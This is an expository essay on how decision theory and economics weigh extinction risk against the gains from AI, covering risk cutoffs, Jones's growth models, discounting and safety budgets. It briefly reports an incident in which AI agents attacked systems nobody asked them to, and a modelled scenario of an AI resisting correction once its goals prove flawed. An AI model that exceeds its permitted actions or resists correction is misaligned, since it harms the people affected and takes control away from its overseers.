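# How Decision-Makers Weigh Catastrophic Risk Against the Gains from Transformative Technology

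## The choice between a large gain and a chance of ruin

Some technologies promise very large gains but also carry a chance of disaster, at worst human extinction. Decision theorists and economists study how people should choose in such cases, and psychologists and political scientists study how they actually choose. In November 2026 the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to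 believe that safe AI was impossible.

This kind of choice is older than AI. Before the Trinity nuclear test of 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Around 2000, physicists argued over whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Governments that set climate policy weigh cheap energy now against a small chance of extreme warming. In each case, going ahead will probably make the world better but may ruin it.

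### What counts as ruin

Scholars disagree about what makes an outcome a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson starts from a train accident in Kaprun, Austria, that killed 155 people. The regional governor called it a catastrophe and the country mourned for two days, yet few Austrians would use the word for the 552 deaths on their roads in a single year. Martin Peterson proposes setting a level of utility and counting every outcome below it as catastrophic. Ralph Keeney compared risks with the same expected number of deaths, and called a risk more catastrophic if it would kill more people in a single event but was less likely to happen. Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm so large and sudden that it seems to break with everything before it.

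Here a catastrophe is a disaster on a global scale. The term "existential risk" is narrower and covers only the risk of human extinction or of a collapse that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a global catastrophe that killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, but the population recovered, which would be impossible after extinction.

### Expected utility and the risk cutoff

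An outcome is one way things could turn out after a choice. Its probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is, and its utility is a number for how good it is in the eyes of whoever is choosing. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It also lists four problems for the theory: infinite or unbounded value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Most of these arise whenever extinction is a possible outcome.

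A small example shows how the rule works. Suppose the world as it stands is worth 100. A new technology would raise that to 125 if it succeeds. If it fails, everyone dies and the value is 0. Write δ for the probability of failure. Then:

EU of holding back = 100

EU of going ahead = (1 − δ) × 125 + δ × 0

Going ahead is at least as good as holding back whenever (1 − δ) × 125 is 100 or more, which means whenever δ is 20% or less. That highest acceptable probability is the risk cutoff, δ*:

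δ* = 1 − 100/125 = 20%

Success adds 25 and failure takes away 100, so the gamble is worth taking only if success is at least four times as likely as failure. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses a model of economic growth to derive a cutoff of the same form, in which the value of a future without AI is divided by the value of a future with it.

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two values. Multiplying both by ten, to 1,000 and 1,250, leaves it at 20%. The number of people alive doesn't change the cutoff either, as long as it is the same in both futures, because twice as many people would lose twice as much from extinction but also gain twice as much from success.

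The cutoff rises quickly with the value of success. A success worth 101 justifies a risk of just under 1%, one worth 200 justifies a 50% chance of extinction, and one worth 1,000 justifies a 90% chance. Anyone who finds the last figure absurd has to say where the reasoning went wrong. Perhaps no world could be ten times as good as this one, perhaps extinction is worse than 0 on this scale, or perhaps expected utility is the wrong rule. Even for a slight improvement on the status quo, the cutoff stays above zero. Stefánsson points out that someone who maximises expected utility will risk any disaster, however bad, for such an improvement if it is likely enough.

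Setting ruin at 0 is a choice of scale. Jones sets the utility of death at zero for convenience, so the result depends on how much better an ordinary life is than death. Suppose someone keeps the present at 100 and success at 125 but puts the end of humanity at −100. The break-even chance of ruin is the gain from success divided by the distance between success and ruin, which is 25/225, or about 11%.

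Within expected utility, then, the disagreement is over which values and probability to use. The values are in units of utility, so a technology that multiplied incomes by ten might raise the value of the world only from 100 to 125 if extra income soon stops adding much to people's lives. The figure of 100 for holding back is also open to dispute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure only a few years later. He argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of such benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. If these concerns reduce the value of holding back from 100 to 90, the cutoff rises to 28%. He also warns of serious economic disruption, which would make success less valuable. If it reduces the value of success from 125 to 110, with holding back still at 100, the cutoff falls to 9%.

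### Losses that nobody can undo

People manage most dangerous technologies by trial and error. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers build the next one differently. This method can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. There are also no past human extinctions to study, and humanity's long survival is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out. Estimates of the probability of extinction therefore have to come from theory and judgement.

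Irreversible loss also weakens one of the usual arguments for expected utility. According to Stefánsson, the two most common are that people who follow the rule can expect to do better in the long run, and that the rule follows from plausible principles of consistent preference. The long-run argument relies on later wins to make up for earlier losses. Suppose a society faces the gamble above five times in a row, at exactly the 20% cutoff, and each success multiplies the value of its world by 1.25. Five successes take that value from 100 to about 305, but the chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The expected utility of the series is still 100, the same as not gambling, even though the society is destroyed in about two cases out of three. A defender of expected utility can accept this result, but must then rely on the principles of consistent preference.

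Decision-makers can learn some things before the point of no return. Amodei describes a 2026 incident, involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He also thinks developers can learn a great deal from the faults of today's models. This is a reason to study small failures closely, though doing so helps only to the extent that they resemble a catastrophic one.

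### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The cutoff can be calculated without a value for δ, but the decision requires one, and often nobody has it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know or can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Economists still call this second case Knightian uncertainty. Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in six is clearly risk in Knight's sense. In everyday speech, and in phrases such as "existential risk", "risk" also covers unknown probabilities. Stefánsson notes that with radically new technologies even the possible bad outcomes may be unknown.

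Deep uncertainty is a broader idea from policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model of what drives the future, the probabilities to put into that model, and how to value the results. The DMDU Society, the professional association for this kind of work, uses a very similar definition. Disputes about value are easier to follow separately, so "deep uncertainty" here means only ignorance or disagreement about the probabilities or about the model that links actions to outcomes.

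A dispute over probabilities matters when the rival figures fall on different sides of the cutoff. Some critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened on Long Island in 2000, feared that it might create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The Harvard Crimson, discussing Posner's work, gives an upper estimate of 1 in 500,000 over the machine's ten years of operation and a rival estimate of 1 in 500 million. Both are far below 20%, but that cutoff applies to a technology that would raise the value of the world by a quarter, which a physics experiment does not do. If the collider raised it by one part in a million, the cutoff would be about one in a million. That falls between the two estimates, so they would lead to opposite decisions.

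With AI, the estimates of risk vary more and the possible gain is far larger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI doom at 99.99%, while AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, calls any number a wild guess and thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. With a cutoff of 20%, development would have to stop on Yampolskiy's estimate but could continue on LeCun's view, and the top of Hinton's range equals the cutoff.

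Writers also disagree about the model. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about.

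The calculation still applies if, as Amodei argues, δ depends on how people build the technology, but each way of building it then has its own δ, and waiting may lower it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and then to compare the remaining risk with the cutoff. When nobody can quantify the remaining risk, this comparison can't be made, and decision theorists turn to other rules, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case.

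### Risk estimates and risk tolerance

People arguing about dangerous technology often confuse risk estimates with risk tolerance. A risk estimate is how probable a person thinks a catastrophe is. Risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe that person would accept for a given gain. Suppose Ada estimates the risk at 20% and would accept up to 30%, while Ben estimates it at 5% and would accept no more than 3%. Ada would build the technology and Ben would not, even though her estimate of the risk is four times his.

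For someone who maximises expected utility, risk tolerance is the probability of ruin at which taking the gamble and declining it have equal expected utility. A person who values the status quo at 100, success at 125 and ruin at 0 tolerates a 20% chance of ruin. Evidence about how the technology behaves should change that person's estimate of the risk, but not their tolerance unless it also changes those values.

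The public debate about AI is mostly about estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which researchers call "p(doom)". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers are hard to compare because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. They also don't measure how much risk the speaker would accept. Elon Musk came closer to addressing that when he told an audience that he would like to be alive to see advanced AI arrive even if it turned out badly. His remark expresses his attitude to the gamble, and would mean the same whether his estimate were 2% or 50%.

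The risk people will tolerate depends on what they stand to gain. A flight saves a traveller some time, so the acceptable risk of dying on it is tiny, but a patient with a fatal disease may sensibly take a drug that kills one patient in ten. Axios also points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Many people find this comparison decisive, but it is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the gain. Doctors do ask for the patient's consent first, however, while no AI company has asked everyone to consent to the risks of AI.

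Going ahead doesn't prove a high tolerance for risk either. Amodei says that Anthropic's founders expected to lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 25% without Anthropic and 24% with it. Someone who believed that could join the company with almost no tolerance for risk, since staying out would be more dangerous. Critics of the company may well reject those figures, but they would then be disagreeing about the estimates rather than about how much risk to tolerate.

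A question about how much risk people would accept has to specify the gain and avoid relying on their estimate of the actual risk. Jones (2025) asks such a question, which he calls the Oppenheimer Question, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In his scenario, advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but there is a small, one-time chance that it kills everyone. Jones asks what chance his audience would accept, 1% or 10%, which they can answer without a view on how dangerous AI really is.

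## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

Jones's answers to the Oppenheimer Question range from about 2% to 57%. They depend mainly on how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives, and on whether AI would also make those lives longer. Consumption means the goods and services a person uses in a year, which economists take as a measure of living standards. In one of Jones's two models, a society decides how long to run a dangerous technology, and in the other, it takes a single gamble.

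### How long to run a dangerous technology

In the simpler model, Jones supposes that consumption per person grows at a rate g for as long as the AI runs, while each year of running it carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Survivors keep the higher consumption for good. With the utility of death set at zero, expected utility is proportional to the chance of survival times the utility of what survivors consume:

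e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of AI pays as long as growth adds more to this than the risk takes away. The two balance when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

The term u′(c) is marginal utility, the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing the utility of a year of life by u′(c) converts it into an amount of consumption, and dividing that amount by c gives v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 for the average American today, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

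If growth is 10% a year and the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of 6, or 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the society should start using AI. At an annual risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so the society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures but thinks the real uncertainty surely covers both.

When to stop depends on how fast v rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and v rises by one whenever the natural logarithm of consumption does. At a 1% annual risk, v has to rise from 6 to 10, which requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the best choice in this case is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in order to become 55 times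 richer. By comparison, income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

Logarithmic utility means that γ, the measure of diminishing returns, equals 1. If γ is 2 and consumption, c, is set to 1 today, then v = 7c − 1, so v is 6 today and reaches 10 when c is 11/7. The society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the society has taken a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

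### Why infinite wealth can have a finite value

The utility function behind these numbers is one that economists use widely. For any γ other than 1 it is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where the constant ū sets how much better life is than death. With γ at 2 and v at 6, this becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Today's utility is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, doubling again to 6.75, and a third time to 6.875. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility never reaches 7 however rich people become.

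In general, each doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much utility as the previous one. If γ is above 1, the additions shrink and their sum is finite, so utility is bounded, meaning it has an upper limit. If γ is 1, the additions stay the same size, and if γ is below 1, they grow. Utility is unbounded in both of these cases.

If γ is 2, the average American therefore already has six sevenths of the well-being that unlimited wealth could provide. Jones makes the same point in slides from August 2025, where he argues that people need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

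### A single gamble

The second model has one immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives it, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, or else becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. The risk cutoff is again one minus the value of the future without AI divided by its value with AI. For infinite consumption and γ above 1, it works out as

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

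Here g₀ is growth without AI and r is the discount rate, which equals pure time preference plus the death rate, minus the birth rate. Jones sets both g₀ and r at 2%. With γ at 2 and v at 6, the first fraction is 1/7 and the second is 1/2, so the cutoff is 1/14, or about 7%. The 1/7 is the share of the best possible life that people still lack. The 1/2 accounts for ordinary growth, which at these rates would close half of that gap anyway, measured in discounted value.

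The table gives Jones's cutoffs for both kinds of success, with and without a halving of mortality.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does if γ is 2 or 3, but it justifies any risk short of certain extinction if γ is 1 or below. Jones finds the second result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1, but his dislike of the result is little evidence of how people value consumption.

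These figures come from the 2023 draft of *The AI Dilemma*. The final version (Jones 2024) appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, and Jones's slides from August 2025 summarise its findings. The slides give 33% for logarithmic utility and 25% for γ = 3 with mortality halved, both close to the draft. For γ = 2 or 3 without longer lives, they give "2% or less", which fits the draft's 1.9% for γ = 3 but not its 4.9% for γ = 2. The 4.9% figure is best read as a few per cent.

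### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality cuts the yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, this raises the cutoff from about 5% to 29%. The discounted value of a future with growth rate g is 7/r − 1/(r + g). With r at 2%, that value is 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and about 342 with 10% growth, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or roughly 5%. Halving mortality as well lowers r to 1.5% and raises the value to 458, so the cutoff becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

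Almost all of that tolerance comes from the longer lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the value would be 438 and the cutoff 26%. People already have nearly all the well-being that consumption can give them, but a second century of life is worth about as much to them as the first. Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series that hosted Jones, describes this as a shift from trading lives against consumption to trading "lives vs lives". Someone who will otherwise die of cancer or heart disease can sensibly accept some risk of dying from AI instead. Amodei's point about his father's death follows the same reasoning.

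The result depends on how much medicine would improve without AI. Jones compares a future in which AI halves mortality with one in which mortality stays at 1% forever. If ordinary research would lower mortality to 0.75%, the future without AI is worth 373 and the cutoff drops from 29% to about 18%. A lower discount rate reduces the cutoff if AI only raises consumption, but increases it if AI extends life.

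### What a year of life is worth

The figure of 6 comes from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how people trade money against small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly that number when they write safety rules. Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year, and divides that by annual consumption of about $40,000 per person.

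The answer is sensitive to the figure used for consumption per person. In his 2025 paper, Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would make v about 4.5. The cutoff for infinite consumption with γ at 2 would then be 9% instead of 7%. In the first model, an annual risk of 2% would no longer rule the technology out, since the stopping point of 10%/2% = 5 is above 4.5. The models also extrapolate from small risks to large ones. A worker's decision to accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk is little evidence of what would persuade that worker to accept a one-in-three risk.

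Because v rises with consumption, rich and poor people would accept different risks even if they have the same utility function. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5, and someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13. In the first model, with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, anyone consuming more than about $63,000 a year would refuse to run the AI at all. The poorer person would run it for 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. For a jump to infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk is 14% for the poorer person and under 4% for the richer one. The poor have more to gain from growth, and the calculation values a year of their lives at less money because they have less to give up for it.

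In Jones's framework, a 1% rise in consumption should raise the money value of a life by γ + 1/v per cent. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2023) cites studies that put the actual rise at 0.5% to 1%. With v at 6, that implies a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. If γ were 2, doubling a person's consumption should more than quadruple the money value of a year of their life, but these studies suggest that it at most doubles that value. With γ below 1, utility has no ceiling, so the model would justify almost any gamble on unlimited growth.

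Studies of how people save and handle financial risk, however, often put γ above 1. These models use γ to describe attitudes to risk, the timing of consumption and the link between income and the value of life, and there is no strong reason why one value should fit all three. The studies Lashkari cites also cover the incomes people have now, so they provide little evidence about a world 55 times richer. Even so, Jones's low cutoffs require γ to be well above 1, and the most relevant evidence, on what people pay to stay alive, does not support that.

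### A much stricter estimate

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses almost the same mathematics and concludes that society should accept hardly any risk. Its planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with AI-driven growth of 30%, discounts the future at 3% a year and has a γ of 1.5. The highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is then 0.28% (misprinted as 0.0028% in one passage). This limit falls to about 1 in 87,000 if γ is 2 and rises to 45% if γ is 1.

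Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from the value of a life-year. Growiec and Prettner assume that life is no better than death at a minimum subsistence level of consumption, and the results in their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calculation. At $40,000 a year, that is $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. People in this model already enjoy 99.5% of the best possible life, so even spectacular growth can add almost nothing. Using Jones's value of 6 and changing nothing else raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The strict cutoff therefore comes more from the extreme value placed on life than from a realistic γ, which is the reason the paper gives.

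Growiec and Prettner also consider delayed extinction, which Jones leaves out. An AI might share human goals at first but resist correction once those goals turn out to be flawed. With the same settings, the planner would accept a 1.2% chance that this kills everyone after 50 years, and would even accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took control. This bizarre-sounding result is equivalent to the 0.28% figure, because a loss 196 years away, discounted at 3% a year, has about 0.28% of the weight of the same loss today. If the danger instead keeps growing with consumption, the planner would almost never go ahead.

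### Death, extinction and the single planner

Setting the utility of death at zero is harmless in itself, because the measured value of life determines the gap in utility between living and dying. Setting the utility of extinction at zero too is more doubtful, because it assumes that nothing is lost beyond the lives themselves. As before, a value below zero lowers the cutoff. If extinction is as bad as the future without AI is good, Jones's cutoff falls from 7% to 3.7%.

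Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones accepts that many people see these as different, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Growiec and Prettner give one reason to think it isn't. After a disaster that kills only some people, the survivors can have children and the population can recover. This concern about permanent loss differs from catastrophe aversion, which is a dislike of many deaths in one event even if humanity recovers.

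Finally, both papers assume a single planner who chooses for everyone and gives everyone the same growth. No such planner exists, and averaging hides the disagreement between people who would benefit greatly from growth and people who are already comfortable. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest unusually low risk aversion. Jones raises a similar possibility about entrepreneurs in slides. Risk aversion could change the decision greatly, since a decision-maker with logarithmic utility would accept an extinction risk of about 35% for 10% growth, while one with γ at 3 would accept about 2%.

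### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year, if the money could remove the whole risk.

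Safety spending probably has limits, so Jones builds a model that includes them. In his baseline case, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1% if nobody spends anything. No amount of spending can remove half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, bringing the total down to 0.75%. Counting only people alive today, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If a future population the size of today's also counts, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

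Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

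These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The equations appear to include all ten years of spending in the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. With ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and it stays there until the initial risk passes about 2.4%.

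With the cost corrected, there is still a case for spending, but it depends much more on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the same equations with the full cost included give a budget of about 8% of GDP a year. At lower risks, much smaller budgets can also be worthwhile if the first safety measures are cheap and effective. Jones's rougher rule multiplies the risk, the value of life and the responsiveness of risk to spending. If the risk is 1% and a 1% increase in spending lowers it by 0.01% of its value, the rule gives a total of $1,000 per person, as Lashkari calculates. Spread over ten years, that is $100 per person a year, or a little over 0.1% of GDP. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020,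 or less than one cent per person.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think democratic governments should rely on that analysis rather than on arguments about the distant future, which would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

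Growiec and Prettner arrive at far larger sums. With γ at 1, AI-driven growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at 30% annual growth, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. The figure therefore describes what a society with explosive growth could afford, and is a poor guide to a safety budget before that growth arrives.

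Jones doesn't expect AI companies to pay for enough safety on their own. Each company can reason that slowing down alone would change little and that it may be more careful than its rivals. He suggests that governments could tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

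## Discounting the future and deciding whose lives count

Jones's cutoffs for a single gamble assume a discount rate of 2% a year, so a year of well-being a century from now counts for about 14% as much as one today. Most of the well-being that extinction would destroy is in the future, so both the discount rate and the choice of whether to count people not yet born can change whether the gamble is worth taking.

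### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually take the discount rate from a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

discount rate = ρ + γg

Here ρ is pure time preference, γ measures diminishing returns to consumption, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The result is the return an investment must earn to justify giving up consumption today.

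The growth term accounts for richer people gaining less from an extra dollar. If consumption grows by 2% a year and γ is 2, an extra dollar adds 1/1.02² as much utility next year as it does now, or about 4% less, so an investment has to return about 4% to compensate. If people also give next year's utility 1% less weight just because it comes later, the required return rises to 5%. In a shrinking economy, g is negative, and a dollar for poorer descendants can be worth more than a dollar today.

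Pure time preference is more controversial. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible", since the date of an enjoyment doesn't change how good it is for the person who has it. Defenders of a positive rate reply that people reveal such a preference whenever they save or borrow, and that without it the present generation could have to make enormous sacrifices for the sake of a long future.

The full discounting rule applies only to extra consumption. When the loss is a year of somebody's life, the growth term drops out, because a year of life isn't worth less to richer people. The only remaining reasons to discount are pure time preference and the chance that nobody will be there to live that year.

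### Stern and Nordhaus on climate change

The best-known dispute over the rule is about climate policy. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that called for strong, immediate action costing about 1% of world output a year. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, replied that emission cuts should start small and grow steeper over time. He traced most of the disagreement to the discount rate.

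| | ρ | γ | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The same damage counts more than 50 times as much on Stern's figures as on Nordhaus's. Stern chose his values on ethical grounds and thought that people should not count for less because they are born later. Nordhaus chose values that matched the returns people actually earn on capital. If other investments return 5.5%, he argued, a society that wants to help its descendants should make those investments first and leave them the proceeds.

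Nordhaus's argument is good for damage that money can repair, but it fails for extinction, because there would be no descendants to receive the proceeds. Much of the dispute also disappears for extinction, because 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates come from the growth term, which doesn't apply to lives. With pure time preference alone, a year of life a century from now counts for 90% of one today on Stern's figures and 23% on Nordhaus's. This fourfold difference grows with time, and after 500 years the weights are 61% and less than 0.1%.

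The two economists' choices of γ also show that whether a high value favours caution depends on the problem. In a growing economy, a high γ weakens the case for protecting richer descendants from climate damage, but in Jones's models it reduces the value of extra wealth and so lowers the extinction risk worth taking to get it.

### The chance of extinction as a discount rate

Stern's 0.1% annual discount rate accounts for the chance that humanity will no longer exist, not for impatience. Over a century, it implies a 9.5% chance of extinction. Even someone who cares equally about every generation has to multiply a future benefit by the probability that anyone will be alive to enjoy it.

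Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate this risk from the ordinary risk of dying. In their model humanity faces a probability M of extinction each year, and if it survives, each individual dies with probability m. A selfish person with no pure time preference gives utility t years ahead a weight of

(1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t

which is the person's chance of living that long. The discount rate is roughly M + m, and it makes no difference to this person whether they die alone or along with everyone else.

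For a family whose births make up for its deaths, m cancels out and the weight becomes (1 − M)^t. Children usually outlive their parents, so having them is a kind of insurance against individual death, but not against extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider the viewpoint of a gene, for which births only partly offset deaths because a child carries half of each parent's genes. In every version, the risk of extinction stays in the discount rate.

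They conclude from this that people who learn extinction is more likely than they thought should become more impatient, which makes anything that pays off later less attractive, including work to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the population is constant and there is no other reason to discount. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/M years, or 1,000 years if M is 0.1% and 100 years if M is 1%. Removing a separate, one-time 1% risk of extinction saves ten expected years if M is 0.1%, but only one if M is 1%.

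The example assumes that nobody can reduce the yearly risk itself. If spending could cut it from 1% to 0.1%, humanity would gain 900 expected years, and the high initial risk would be a strong reason to spend. People who ignore the danger would not necessarily do more about it, either. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible has no reason to pay to prevent it, and Growiec and Prettner name such dismissal as a separate obstacle. The paradox therefore applies best to a society that faces several large risks and can reduce only one of them.

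### Why caring more about the future can justify more risk

It seems natural that a lower discount rate should make people more careful with humanity's future. In Jones's model it does so only if AI raises consumption without lengthening lives. He lowers the discount rate from 2% to 0.55% and recalculates the cutoffs for infinite consumption with γ at 2:

| | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 0.55% |
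|---|---|---|
| Mortality unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Mortality halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |

In the top row, AI's benefit is temporary because ordinary growth of 2% a year would slowly close the gap between today's utility of 6 and the maximum of 7. AI closes the gap at once, which is worth 1/(r + 0.02), where r is the discount rate. A future spent entirely at maximum utility is worth 7/r. The cutoff is the first value divided by the second. At a discount rate of 2% it is 25/350, or 7.1%, and at 0.55% it is about 39/1,273, or 3.1%. As r approaches zero, the cutoff falls to zero, because the value of the future grows without limit while the value of getting rich sooner does not.

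In the bottom row, AI's benefit lasts forever. Halving mortality lowers Jones's discount rate by half a percentage point. That makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more if the rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, but 11 times as much if it falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. In the second case, the future without AI is worth about 1,234 and the future with AI 14,000, so the cutoff is 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91%.

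Part of this result comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He also tests a world that lasts 10,000 years and has a million births each year. Its population settles at 100 million with 1% mortality and 200 million with 0.5%. With no discounting, the cutoff in this world is about one half, lower than 91% but still very high.

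As with Jones's earlier cutoffs, even more depends on whether medicine would improve without AI. If ordinary medicine achieved the same halving 100 years later, people in the 10,000-year world would lose only about 0.5% of all the years they could live by rejecting AI, and the cutoff would drop from about 50% to about 0.5%. Longer lives, like higher consumption, would come anyway, and AI would only bring them sooner. Anyone who gives the distant future great weight would therefore accept much less risk if rejecting AI only delayed longer lives than if it ruled them out.

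### Existing people and possible people

A delay that does little harm to humanity as a whole can still deprive people alive today of all the technology's benefits, since they may die before the delay ends. Jones's planner takes an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might live in the future as well as people alive today. A person-affecting view, as used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist.

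In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a technologically advanced civilisation could spread through space and support vast numbers of happy lives, so every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of possible well-being. On the impersonal view, safety still matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay is tiny by comparison. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

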